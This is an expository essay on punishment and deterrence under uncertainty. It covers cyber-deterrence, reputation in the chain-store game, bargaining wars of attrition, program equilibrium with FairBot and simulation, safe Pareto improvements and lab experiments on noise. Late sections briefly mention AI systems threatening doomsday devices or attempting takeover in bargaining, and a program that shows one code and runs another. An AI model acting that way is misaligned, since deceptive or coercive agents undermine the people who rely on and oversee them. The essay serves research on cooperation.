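These failures occur because the defender chooses its response after the attack, when retaliation can no longer prevent it. A defender that commits to a response beforehand can also take into account the attacks it will deter. Baliga and colleagues prove that every attacker then attacks less often or just as often. To achieve this, the defender must retaliate more after some kinds of evidence, but it may retaliate less after others.

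In their example, a single attacker has an opportunity to attack half the time. Clear evidence is three times as likely after an attack as after no attack, while ambiguous evidence is equally likely either way. The defender's gain from justified retaliation varies, so the defender retaliates only some of the time after a given kind of evidence.

| | Without commitment | With commitment |
|---|---|---|
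| Attacks per opportunity | 100% | 50% |
| Retaliation after ambiguous evidence | 50% | 0% |
| Retaliation after clear evidence | 50% | 75% |
| Chance of retaliating when there was no attack | 12.5% | 9.4% |

Without commitment, attacks are so common that when the evidence is ambiguous, an attack has happened half the time, which is sometimes enough for the defender to retaliate. But this retaliation deters nobody, because attacking does not make ambiguous evidence more likely. If the defender commits to responding more often to clear evidence, it deters half of the attacks. An attack has then happened in only a quarter of the ambiguous cases, so retaliating in them is no longer worthwhile. The defender suffers fewer attacks and retaliates less overall.

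More generally, a defender who can commit to a policy in advance shifts retaliation towards the more informative evidence. Baliga and colleagues contrast this with Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's proposal to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack launched from their territory. A server's location is often weak evidence of who was behind an attack, and as a policy deters more attacks, false alarms make up a larger share of the remaining warnings.

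The model also gives a reason to be cautious about punishing mildly when the evidence is weak. Adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's arsenal always improves deterrence in the model, although the model leaves out dangers such as making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal. Adding a milder weapon can weaken deterrence, because an uncertain defender may use the milder weapon when it would otherwise have used a stronger one. A punisher that wants to vary its penalties with the evidence, as Lando proposes, may therefore have to commit in advance to when it will use the mild ones.

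### One known counterpart with unclear motives

The results about commitment and refining evidence also apply when there is only one possible offender. An attack then corresponds to a deliberately unfair act, and a false alarm to an accident or a misreading. A punisher that learns to recognise one sure sign of bad faith may start to excuse every case without that sign, which the other side can exploit. The punisher can avoid this by committing to respond to those other cases as it did before.

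Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, also study a single attacker, but let the defender signal its ability to retaliate. Their model has one equilibrium in which the signals deter the attacker and another in which the defender gains by luring the attacker into attacking more. Announcing a capacity to punish therefore doesn't always act as a binding commitment would.

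The sheltering effect works differently with a lone offender, which can hide deliberate acts among its accidents but does not have more genuine accidents because the punisher is more lenient. An agent that can influence its own error rate is an exception, since it might have reason to stay careless so that its deliberate acts are harder to identify. Rubinstein's rule excludes this case by treating α as fixed and known.

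In Baliga and colleagues' model, the defender also wants to retaliate once it is sure who is guilty, unlike a responder in a single ultimatum game who cares only about money.

Under Rubinstein's rule, a responder can identify a proposer that offers $3 too often for all of those offers to be slips, but it treats greedy and sincere proposers with the same record alike. This does little harm if both would make better offers to avoid refusals. But if the proposer is stubborn, its record never improves, and the responder keeps giving up $3 in almost every round without changing the proposer's offers.

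## Punishing to build a reputation

Refusing a stubborn proposer's $3 offers cannot improve them, but it may still benefit the responder if other proposers are watching. They do not know how the responder will treat them, and each refusal makes them expect more refusals. The relevant uncertainty here is the proposers' uncertainty about the responder, who can profit from it by being harsh.

### The chain-store game

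Reinhard Selten set out the problem in a game about a chain store with branches in several towns. In each town in turn, a potential competitor decides whether to enter the market, having seen what happened in the earlier towns. If it enters, the chain can share the market or fight a price war.

| | Entrant gets | Incumbent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | a |
| Entrant comes in, incumbent shares | b | 0 |
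| Entrant comes in, incumbent fights | b − 1 | −1 |

Here a is greater than 1 and b lies between 0 and 1. In the last town the incumbent has no later entrants to deter, so it shares. The last entrant knows this and comes in whatever happened before. Fighting in the second-to-last town therefore deters nobody, and the same argument works back to the first town. Selten called this a paradox because it seems obvious that the incumbent should fight the first few entrants to deter the rest, yet by this argument even an incumbent that had fought every entrant so far would not deter the next one.

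*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) resolved the paradox by adding a small probability that the incumbent is "tough", meaning that it would rather fight than share. A "weak" incumbent, which has the payoffs in the table, can then fight to pass as tough.

An entrant's expected payoff from entering is b minus the probability of a fight, so it stays out if that probability is greater than b. In the last market only a tough incumbent fights, so the entrant stays out if p, the probability it assigns to the incumbent being tough, is greater than b.

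Suppose two markets are left and p is below b. If a weak incumbent always fought, a fight would reveal nothing and the last entrant would come in anyway. If it never fought, a single fight would prove toughness and be well worth faking. In equilibrium it fights just often enough that the belief after a fight is exactly b. By Bayes' rule, that belief is p divided by the total probability of a fight, which must therefore be p/b. The entrant stays out if p/b is greater than b, or in other words if p is greater than b². Each further market multiplies the threshold by b again, so with n markets left, the entrant stays out if

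p > bⁿ.

With b = 0.5 and ten markets left, the threshold is 1/1,024, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a tough incumbent is enough to keep the entrant out.

The next table starts from that belief and covers the case where, from the ninth-to-last market on, every entrant comes in and the incumbent fights each time.

| Markets left | Belief needed to deter entry | Entrant's belief | Chance that a weak incumbent would fight |
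|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.098% | 0.1% | 51% |
| 9 | 0.20% | 0.1% | 26% |
| 8 | 0.39% | 0.39% | 50% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 6.25% | 47% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 43% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

With more than ten markets left, a weak incumbent would fight any entrant, so none enters and it never has to fight. Near the end it starts to give way. Only about one weak incumbent in a thousand would keep fighting from the ninth-to-last market to the second-to-last, so an incumbent that has done so looks as likely to be tough as weak. In a series of 30 markets, entrants stay out of the first 21, so a weak incumbent earns 21a on average, compared with nothing if everyone were certain that it was weak.

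One act of sharing destroys the reputation, because a tough incumbent never shares. Kreps and Wilson think this fragility helps make a reputation powerful, since an incumbent with so much to lose has good reason to fight.

### Entrants who suspect a fixed rule

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar results by assuming a different kind of uncertainty. In their model, fighting always costs the incumbent more than sharing, but entrants think it might follow a simple rule, such as always fighting. The incumbent's cost of fighting varies, and so does what each entrant could earn elsewhere. An incumbent that would fight with few markets left would also fight with more left, so price wars become less likely as fewer markets remain.

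Even a very slight suspicion that the incumbent always fights can be enough to limit entry. Suppose every entrant could earn at least three quarters as much elsewhere as it would get from sharing the market. If entrants think there is a one in a thousand chance that the incumbent follows an always-fight rule, an incumbent that fights every time will face at most 4 entrants, however many markets there are. At one in a million the limit is 9, and at one in a billion it is 14.

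Some entrants have such poor alternatives that they enter the market even when a fight is certain. Fighting cannot change what these entrants do, but the incumbent fights them anyway because later entrants are watching. Milgrom and Roberts mention shipping companies that used "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers, and suggest that a firm considering entry into an industry where incumbents had responded this way for a century would expect the same treatment.

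Even an entrant that knows the incumbent is weak may stay out. Milgrom and Roberts give an example with two entrants, in which the first knows that the incumbent loses by fighting, and the incumbent knows that the first entrant knows this. But the incumbent thinks there is a 50% chance that the second entrant is still unsure. Fighting the first entrant costs the incumbent 0.2 and gives it a 50% chance of keeping the second out. Keeping the second out is worth 1, so the incumbent expects to gain 0.3 by fighting, and the first entrant stays out.

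The main weakness of these models is that a tiny doubt has large effects. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist who chose the doubt cleverly could obtain almost any result, and game theory doesn't determine which doubt to choose. For example, if entrants thought the incumbent might be following a rule of always sharing, but ruled out a rule of always fighting, a fight would prove only that it wasn't following the sharing rule.

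### What a patient player can secure

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a more general result for a long-lived player that meets a series of short-lived opponents. Such a player has a fixed action it would most like to commit to, and the payoff from that commitment is called the Stackelberg payoff. If opponents assign any positive probability to the player always taking that action, then in every Nash equilibrium a sufficiently patient player gets at least close to the Stackelberg payoff.

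The proof, which Manea (2016) sets out in *Reputation*, limits how often opponents can be wrong. In the chain-store game with b = 0.5, an entrant comes in only if it thinks the probability of a fight is at most one half. If the incumbent then fights, the entrants' belief that it always fights at least doubles. Starting from one in a thousand, the belief can double only nine times before it would exceed 100%. An incumbent that always fights therefore has at most nine fights, and in the worst case they all come first. With a = 2 and a discount factor of δ, its average payoff is then at least

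2δ⁹ − (1 − δ⁹).

This comes to 0.16 at a discount factor of 0.9, 1.74 at 0.99 and 1.97 at 0.999, compared with a Stackelberg payoff of 2. A weak incumbent could copy this behaviour, so it cannot do worse than this in equilibrium.

Levine and Fudenberg add that the result needs modifying when players do not move simultaneously, because opponents may be unable to tell two strategies apart. Suppose a responder wants a reputation for accepting $5 and refusing less, but proposers fear that it refuses everything below $6. They offer $6, it accepts, and they never learn that it would have accepted $5. The chain-store game avoids this problem because an entrant that does not expect the incumbent to fight will enter and see it fight.

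### Reputations that fade

Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, found that a patient player can still secure close to its Stackelberg payoff when opponents see only noisy signals, as long as the signals eventually reveal how it has been acting. But Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that such a reputation cannot last forever.

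In their example, a long-lived player chooses each round whether to keep up a policy that lowers its payoff in that round. The policy could be a readiness to punish. The opponent it faces that round responds favourably only if it thinks the player is probably keeping up the policy.

| | Favourable response | Unfavourable response |
|---|---|---|
| Player keeps up the policy | 2 | 0 |
| Player lets it lapse | 3 | 1 |

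(The figures are the long-lived player's payoffs.)

Suppose opponents see a good signal 90% of the time when the player keeps up the policy and 10% of the time when it does not. If they know that the player cares only about its own payoffs, they must sometimes respond unfavourably to bad signals to give it a reason to keep up the policy. The player can then average at most 1.875, or 1.25 if the signals are right only 70% of the time. The same limits applied to the two partners who shared a signal of each other's effort. But if there is some chance that the player is committed to the policy, a sufficiently patient player averages almost 2 or more. A reputation thus lets the player avoid the losses from false punishment, though only for a time.

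The reputation could last only if opponents believed that even an uncommitted player almost always kept up the policy. Otherwise they would eventually learn from the signals which kind of player they faced. But if they believed this, they would put a bad signal down to bad luck and hardly change their opinion. The uncommitted player could then let the policy lapse at almost no risk, so it would, and its reputation would fade as opponents learned from many rounds of signals that it was uncommitted.

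The two results are compatible because one concerns the player's average payoff from the start and the other concerns the distant future. The more patient the player is, the longer the profitable period can last. A reputation can also last if opponents keep having reason to doubt, for example because the player might occasionally be replaced. When opponents see every action perfectly, a single lapse can expose the player, and the risk of exposure can sustain a reputation indefinitely.

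Cripps and colleagues point out that when a policy is random, even a perfectly observed action is only a noisy sign of the policy behind it. This is a problem for a responder that wants to be known for graded rejection. The rule prescribes accepting a $3 offer 71% of the time, so one extra acceptance does not prove that the responder has broken the rule, and it is tempted to accept a little too often. If low offers keep arriving, its record will eventually show that it is a dove. A responder known for refusing every low offer loses more by refusing, but proposers can tell that it has broken its rule as soon as it accepts one.

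### When both sides may be stubborn

An incumbent's reputation is valuable because the entrants have none to protect. When Kreps and Wilson modeled a single repeated entrant that could also be tough, each side kept fighting, hoping the other would give in first. Abreu and Gul (2000) built a theory of bargaining on such contests in *Bargaining and Reputation*.

Two players divide a sum of 1 and demand shares α₁ and α₂, which add up to more than 1. Each player may be stubborn, either by nature or by deliberate commitment, and never accept less than its demand. A rational player can pretend to be stubborn. Once it shows that it is not, it has to accept the other side's demand almost immediately, because the other side may be stubborn and, if it is not, would gain by pretending. The players therefore enter a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to concede.

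Suppose player 1 can concede now and take 1 − α₂. If it loses value at a rate r₁ through delay, waiting for a short time dt costs it r₁(1 − α₂)dt. If player 2 concedes at a rate λ₂, there is a probability λ₂dt that it does so during that time. Player 1 then gets α₁ instead of 1 − α₂, which is a gain of α₁ + α₂ − 1. Player 1 is willing either to wait or to concede only if the cost and the expected gain are equal, so

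λ₂ = r₁(1 − α₂)/(α₁ + α₂ − 1).

Swapping the players in the formula gives λ₁. The more impatient player 1 is, the faster player 2 has to concede to keep it waiting.

Now suppose both players demand $7 out of $10, the money loses value to them at a rate of 10% a day, and each has a 1% chance of being stubborn. Each concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.075, or about 7.5% a day, so the first concession takes about a week on average. If neither has conceded after 61 days, each knows that the other is stubborn, and they never agree. The chance of this is only 1 in 10,000, so nearly all the loss comes from delay. Each rational player expects $3, the same as it would get by conceding at the start, while an immediate even split would give each $5. As long as both demand $7, each would still expect $3 even if the chance of stubbornness were one in a million.

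A player can do better by demanding less, if a modest demand is as likely as a greedy one to come from a stubborn type. Suppose player 1 demands $6 and player 2 still demands $7. Player 2 now has less to gain by waiting, so player 1 has to concede faster to keep player 2 willing to wait. Each moment player 1 holds out is therefore stronger evidence that it is stubborn. For player 2's reputation for stubbornness to keep up, a rational player 2 must sometimes give in immediately, and the overall chance that player 2 does so is 68%.

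| Player 1 demands | Player 2 demands | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | $7 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| $6 | $7 | $5.05 | $4.00 |
| $6 | $6 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| $5.50 | $6 | $4.60 | $4.50 |

(The expectations are for rational players.)

If there are stubborn types with many different demands, this advantage pushes both players towards moderate demands. Abreu and Gul prove that, as stubbornness becomes rare, the delay disappears and the players' shares become inversely proportional to their rates of impatience. Equally patient players then split the sum evenly, and a player that loses value twice as fast as the other gets a third. When offers are frequent, their order after the opening demands makes no difference.

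*Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015) tested the model in the laboratory by introducing stubborn types. As the theory predicts, other subjects imitated them.

### When severity is worth its cost

A responder in a series of $10 games gives up $3 by refusing a $3 offer and gains $2 each time a later proposer offers $5 instead. Refusing for the sake of reputation therefore loses money with the last proposer or the one before it. With two later proposers, it pays only if it changes both their offers. If the series is endless and the refusal changes every later offer, it pays at any discount factor above 0.6. Severity is easiest to justify early in a long series, when many proposers will hear of the refusal and are still unsure what the responder will do.

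Repeated offers from a single proposer can create the same incentive. Hwang (2024), in *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference*, studies a proposer that makes a new offer every period and learns from the replies. Accepting a bad offer reveals that the responder is weak, and later offers will be no better and may be worse. The responder is therefore reluctant to accept unless the offer also compensates it for those future losses. It may also gain by setting a minimum in advance and refusing to look at anything lower.

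Refusing an unfair offer earns a responder no useful reputation if it won't meet the same proposer again and nobody else hears about the refusal. Harsh punishment also doesn't help a punisher that others have already seen give in, if they take that as proof of weakness. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, once the incumbent has shared the market, entrants ignore any later fights.

Harsh punishment also gains little when the other side has a reputation to protect. Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, notes that a patient player dominates when only it can build a reputation, but if both players can, they end up in a war of attrition. When both demanded $7 in the example, neither gained anything on average by holding out, and the delay cost the pair $4 of the $10.

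## Deciding by reading the other agent's program

The approaches so far mostly accept the punisher's doubt and adjust the punishment to it. When the other agent is a program, the punisher may remove the doubt by reading the code before it acts. In the opening calculation, a fair agent lost something to false punishment because its conduct sometimes produced a bad signal. If the code shows exactly what the other agent will do, a fair agent never produces a bad signal, so it loses nothing however harsh the punishment is.

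### Programs that cooperate with their copies

Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in *Program equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs an action. Two programs are in program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

If both players in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against every other program, each gets 3 points. A player who submits a different program gets at most 1, because the other player's program defects. In repeated play, a defector gains 2 points before the punishment begins, but here the punishment comes in the same round, so neither player can gain by switching programs.

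The threat to defect doesn't reduce anyone's payoff in equilibrium because nobody triggers it. It is also credible because a submitted program's reply is already fixed, whereas a responder offered $3 can still change its mind about refusing. The model has no noise, so the punishment can't be triggered by accident.

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for such games. Programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least what the others could hold it down to. These payoffs can be very unequal. For example, one program could always cooperate while the other cooperates 40% of the time, giving them 1.2 and 4.2, with each set to defect if the other's code departs from this arrangement. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Reading code can therefore make a fair outcome stable, but it doesn't ensure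 that the players reach one.

### Why exact matching is brittle

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself punishes any difference in the code. If one player adds a comment, both programs defect, even though the comment doesn't change how either would behave. This false punishment comes from a poor test of conduct rather than from noise.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit the copy-matching program to earlier work by J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee as well as to Tennenholtz. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues report in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two programs would have defected against each other. A program could instead include a list of acceptable opponents, but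 its designer would have to anticipate every one of them.

A more natural approach is to run the other program and copy what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another inside it, and neither program ever decides.

### Proving that the other side will cooperate

Barasz and colleagues avoid the endless simulation with a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its axioms prove only true statements, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

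It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Mutual cooperation would be consistent, but mutual defection seems consistent too, because each program could defect when it cannot rule out that the other will. The answer follows from Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. These systems can also express statements about programs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself.

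Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable. A proof of P also proves that the second program cooperates, which is what the first program is looking for, so the first program cooperates.
2. By the same reasoning, the second program cooperates too. So if P is provable, P is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 rely only on the code of the two programs, so the formal system can carry them out itself.
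4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
5. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result. The two programs need not be copies, and they can be in different programming languages.

Many readers find the proof unsatisfying because it gives no reason that a player could imagine having. The essay *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* suggests an alternative based on betrayal, which means defecting against someone who provably cooperates. A fair player cooperates if it can prove that the other side won't betray it. Such a player never betrays anyone, because if an opponent provably cooperates, the player can prove that the opponent won't betray it, and so cooperates too. Two fair players who know this about each other therefore cooperate. The two definitions of fairness are equivalent, but proving this still requires Löb's theorem.

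What the program does when it finds no proof matters a great deal. If a program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, two such programs defect against each other. The same five steps show this when P is the statement that both programs defect. Two FairBots cooperate, even though their default of defecting is harsher.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it could safely get 5 points by defecting. Barasz and colleagues propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector before cooperating with it. LaVictoire and colleagues defend exploiting unconditional cooperators by comparing them to a cold virus. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody feels they owe it anything in return. PrudentBot's rule also discourages designers from submitting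 a program that never punishes, like a dove, because that program would get 0 against PrudentBot.

No program can search for proofs forever. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that mutual cooperation survives if the programs consider only proofs up to some sufficiently large length, such as a million characters, and defect if they find none. But failing to find a proof within that limit doesn't show that the other program will defect, so some of the doubt that reading the code was supposed to remove comes back. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do. A FairBot with a limit on proof length would defect against such a network even if the network was going to cooperate.

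### Simulation with a random end

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) returned to simulation and added a way for it to stop. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

If two such programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first again, and so on. At each level, the program cooperates without simulating anything with probability ε. The probability that the chain continues past n levels is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, and the chain has 1/ε levels on average. If ε is 1/3, the average is three levels, and the chance of going past 20 is about 1 in 3,000. The innermost program cooperates and every other program copies the move of the one it simulates, so both players always cooperate.

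A larger ε saves computing time but makes the program easier to exploit. Suppose the other program defects with probability d. Oesterheld's program runs it separately from the real game, so it defects with probability (1 − ε)d, independently of what the other program really does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the other program expects

3 + 2d − 3(1 − ε)d − (1 − ε)d².

It gains 2 points by defecting, loses 3 when Oesterheld's program defects, and loses 1 more when both defect. If d is small, the last term is negligible, and defecting raises its score unless 3(1 − ε) is at least 2, which means ε is at most 1/3. For any such ε, the whole expression is less than 3 for every positive d, so defecting more often does not help either. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable for ε up to 1/3.

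| The other program defects | It expects, ε = 10% | ε = 33% | ε = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 2.82 | 2.97 | 3.08 |
| 60% of the time | 2.26 | 2.76 | 3.12 |
| Always | 1.40 | 2.33 | 3.00 |

At 50%, a program that always defects breaks even, but one that defects some of the time gains. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses milder payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, so the gain from defecting is 1 instead of 2 and the limit rises to 2/3.

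The limit of 1/3 is the same as the generosity limit for tit-for-tat players because both strategies leave a defection unpunished with a fixed probability. In both cases, a player that rarely defects gains 2 by defecting and loses 3 if it is punished. In the repeated game, the gain comes in one round and the loss in the next. In the program game, the gain comes when the other program defects in the real run, and the loss when it defects in the simulated one. Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat, since both start by cooperating and then copy the other player.

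Tit-for-tat players who set the value well below the limit forgive too little and get stuck retaliating against each other after mistakes. Oesterheld's programs make no mistakes, so a smaller ε only increases their computing time.

Simulation depends only on how the other program behaves, so it works for a neural network that nobody can prove anything about. Oesterheld also found that his program cooperates with both FairBot and PrudentBot, although the copy-matching program and any of these three would defect against each other. PrudentBot needs a small adjustment, because Oesterheld's program cooperates with an unconditional defector with probability ε. If PrudentBot requires a proof that this never happens, it defects, so the requirement has to be relaxed to defection with probability 1 − ε.

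### What simulation can and cannot enforce

The original program can run only one simulation at a time. With three players, a program might simulate both others, and each simulation would start two more. Cooper and colleagues calculate that with ε at 10%, such programs would finish at most 11% of the time.

To solve this, each program first draws a random number of rounds and simulates all the programs over that many earlier rounds. It controls their random numbers so that each simulated program acts as if it were on an earlier round and runs fewer simulations. The program also has access to a longer history, which matters when its move depends on who defected first. If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

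Without shared random numbers, programs can't achieve some of these outcomes. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A pirate who runs off alone gets 14, and two pirates who both hire lawyers can limit everyone to 9. Suppose one pirate's program has him run off three quarters of the time. Each of the other two programs detects this in at most three quarters of its own runs, but not in the same ones, so they often fail to hire lawyers together. His expected payoff is at least 10.66, more than the 10 he would get if everyone cooperated. No program that relies only on simulation can sustain full cooperation in this game without shared random numbers.

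The difficulty disappears when each player's action adds a separate amount to everyone's payoff, as in Sigmund's game of costs and benefits. In other games, more checking can help. In another example from Cooper and colleagues, the first player can keep $3 or send it to the second player, in which case it doubles to $6. The second player can then return $4 and keep $2, or keep everything. Keeping everything gains the second player an extra $4, but the first player can punish this only by sending nothing, which takes away the $2 that a fair second player would keep.

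Suppose the first player's program simulates the second once and sends the money if the result is fair. A second player that is greedy a quarter of the time then earns $2.25 on average, more than the $2 it would earn by always being fair. If the program simulates the second player twice and requires both results to be fair, that average falls to $1.69, and no rate of greed earns more than always being fair. The first player cannot make the punishment any heavier, but it can make detection nearly twice as likely. This takes a program only one more simulation, whereas Becker regarded increasing detection as the expensive option.

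### Punishing by degrees

A program can also adjust its response to how unfair the other program's demand is. Suppose two programs each demand a share of $10 and get nothing if the demands add up to more than $10. One program could simulate the other before making its own demand. If the other demands more than $5, it demands only what is left with the probability from Yudkowsky's rule, such as 71% for a demand of $7. Otherwise it demands $5. It can also demand $5 without simulating, with a small probability, to keep the simulations from going on forever.

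Reading the responder's program removes two difficulties with graded rejection. First, a designer can see a 71% acceptance rate in the code, which the responder could not demonstrate by accepting one offer. Second, because its policy is visible, the responder does not have to punish more harshly to make up for the doves in the population.

But the designers can still make incompatible choices, because they have to submit their programs before they see each other's. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) illustrates this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their owners. If both assistants choose slot 1, the first owner gets 3 and the second gets 1. Slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and slot 3 gives each owner 1. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get nothing.

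A flexible program would ask for its owner's favourite slot but give way to a program that always insists on the other slot. If each designer expects the other to submit a flexible program, each does best to submit one that always insists. The two programs then fail to agree on a meeting, even though they can read each other perfectly, because each designer had to choose a program without knowing what the other would submit.

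### Making conflict cheaper

One response is to make the resulting conflict less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every agent at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, introduced the idea. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as the war would have.

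DiGiovanni and colleagues, who work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, build such improvements out of renegotiation programs. Each contains a default program and works in three steps:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it runs its default program.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both default programs played each other.
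3. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, it carries out its part of that improvement. Otherwise it sticks to the default.

In the scheduling example, two programs that insist on different slots could agree to fall back on slot 3, so that each gets 1 instead of nothing.

The programs might also disagree about which improvement to choose, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, and this set can depend on the other program's code. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule selects an outcome they share. They prove that, under certain assumptions about what the players believe, each player is willing to use a program that guarantees every player at least their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the scheduling game, that payoff is 1 point for each player.

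The value of this guarantee depends on the game. If two players can divide $10 in any way, the worst efficient outcome for either of them is getting $0, so the guarantee adds nothing. It is most valuable when conflict is much worse than giving in completely, as in a war.

Making conflict less harmful might also encourage greater demands. Suppose the first designer in the scheduling game expects the other program to insist on slot 2 with probability x and to give way otherwise. Agreeing to slot 2 gets the designer 1. Insisting on slot 1 gets 3(1 − x) on average, so it is better only if x is below 2/3. If a clash leads to slot 3 instead, insisting gets 3 − 2x on average, which is more than 1 unless the other program is certain to insist.

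DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) addresses this problem by requiring agents to bargain as if conflict were still as harmful as before. In his example, one AI demands 50% of the influence over a successor's values, while another demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but if they fail to agree, both attempt a takeover without doomsday devices.

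The agenda considers two definitions of an unchanged demand. An agent's demand could be the same as if the other side had not taken part in the arrangement, or the same as if the agent had known in advance that the other side would not take part. An agent that demands 60% whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded 50% had it known in advance that the other side would refuse, meets the first condition but not the second. DiGiovanni leaves open whether the stricter condition is necessary. He also acknowledges that the 2024 procedure needs revision, because it offers the fallback unconditionally and so an aggressive bargainer risks little.

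Another approach uses surrogate goals, which Oesterheld proposed in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. An agent gives its successor an extra goal, such as preventing some harmless event. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor can then threaten to cause that event, and if they carry out the threat, the original agent loses nothing it cared about. The successor must give in to such threats as readily as to real ones, or the other side has no reason to use them instead.

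Some arrangements do not require either side to read code. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), players settle a dispute through a "token" game, in which an outcome worth v becomes worth 0.6v + 2. This improves every outcome worth less than 5. The players still rank outcomes and gambles as before, so they have reason to make the same choices. Someone can check afterwards whether they kept their commitments, so a court can enforce the arrangement as a contract.

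### The code that runs

Program equilibrium depends on each side reading the code that the other actually runs. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players can read each other's code precisely, and leave weaker assumptions to future work. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, come closer to meeting this condition than most agents do.

The agents also have to read each other's programs before they commit. DiGiovanni describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may commit before discovering that their demands are incompatible.

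Renegotiation requires even more, because each side must be able to check what the other would have demanded under different circumstances. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might avoid this requirement, since the other side would only need to verify that the agent's goal had changed.

Neither proof nor simulation protects against a player that shows one program and runs another. Such a player can show FairBot and run a program that always defects. An honest FairBot will correctly prove that the program it was shown cooperates, so it will cooperate and get 0 while the cheat gets 5. Writing a harsher punishment into the honest program would not help, because that program responds only to the code it was shown.

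## Does harsh punishment still work when signals are noisy?

Agents that cannot read each other's code have to judge conduct from imperfect signals, and theorists disagree about what to do when the signals get worse. Repeated-game theorists recommend forgiving more when mistakes are common, while deterrence theorists recommend heavier penalties when unfair conduct is hard to detect. Both recommendations rest on models in which agents choose their best replies, but real agents may react to noise differently.

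Noise can change the act, the record of the act, or the penalty. When it changes the penalty, nobody knows in advance how much harm a punishment will do. The experiments differ in which of the three they disturb. An error in the act hurts the partner immediately, while an error in the record does no harm until someone punishes a player because of it.

### People wait before they punish

Fudenberg and colleagues added noise to players' moves. Their 384 subjects played repeated prisoner's dilemmas at Harvard that continued after each round with probability 7/8. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, so the benefit-to-cost ratio was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. In these four treatments, the computer reversed one move in eight. Two more treatments kept the ratio at 4 and lowered the error rate to 1/16 or zero.

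At the lowest ratio, constant defection is the only equilibrium, and subjects cooperated in 32% of rounds. At the three higher ratios, where cooperation can be an equilibrium, they cooperated in 49–61%. In the noisy treatments where cooperation could be an equilibrium, subjects cooperated in 63–77% of the rounds that followed a partner's first defection. In games without errors, including those from two earlier studies, the range was 13–42%. Many subjects said afterwards that they had thought the first defection was an accident.

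The next table compares the three error rates at a ratio of 4.

| Error rate | Cooperation overall | Cooperation after a partner's first defection | Return to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Errors at a rate of 1/16 did not measurably reduce cooperation, but errors at a rate of 1/8 did. Subjects were also somewhat more patient at 1/16 than at 1/8, which surprised Fudenberg and colleagues.

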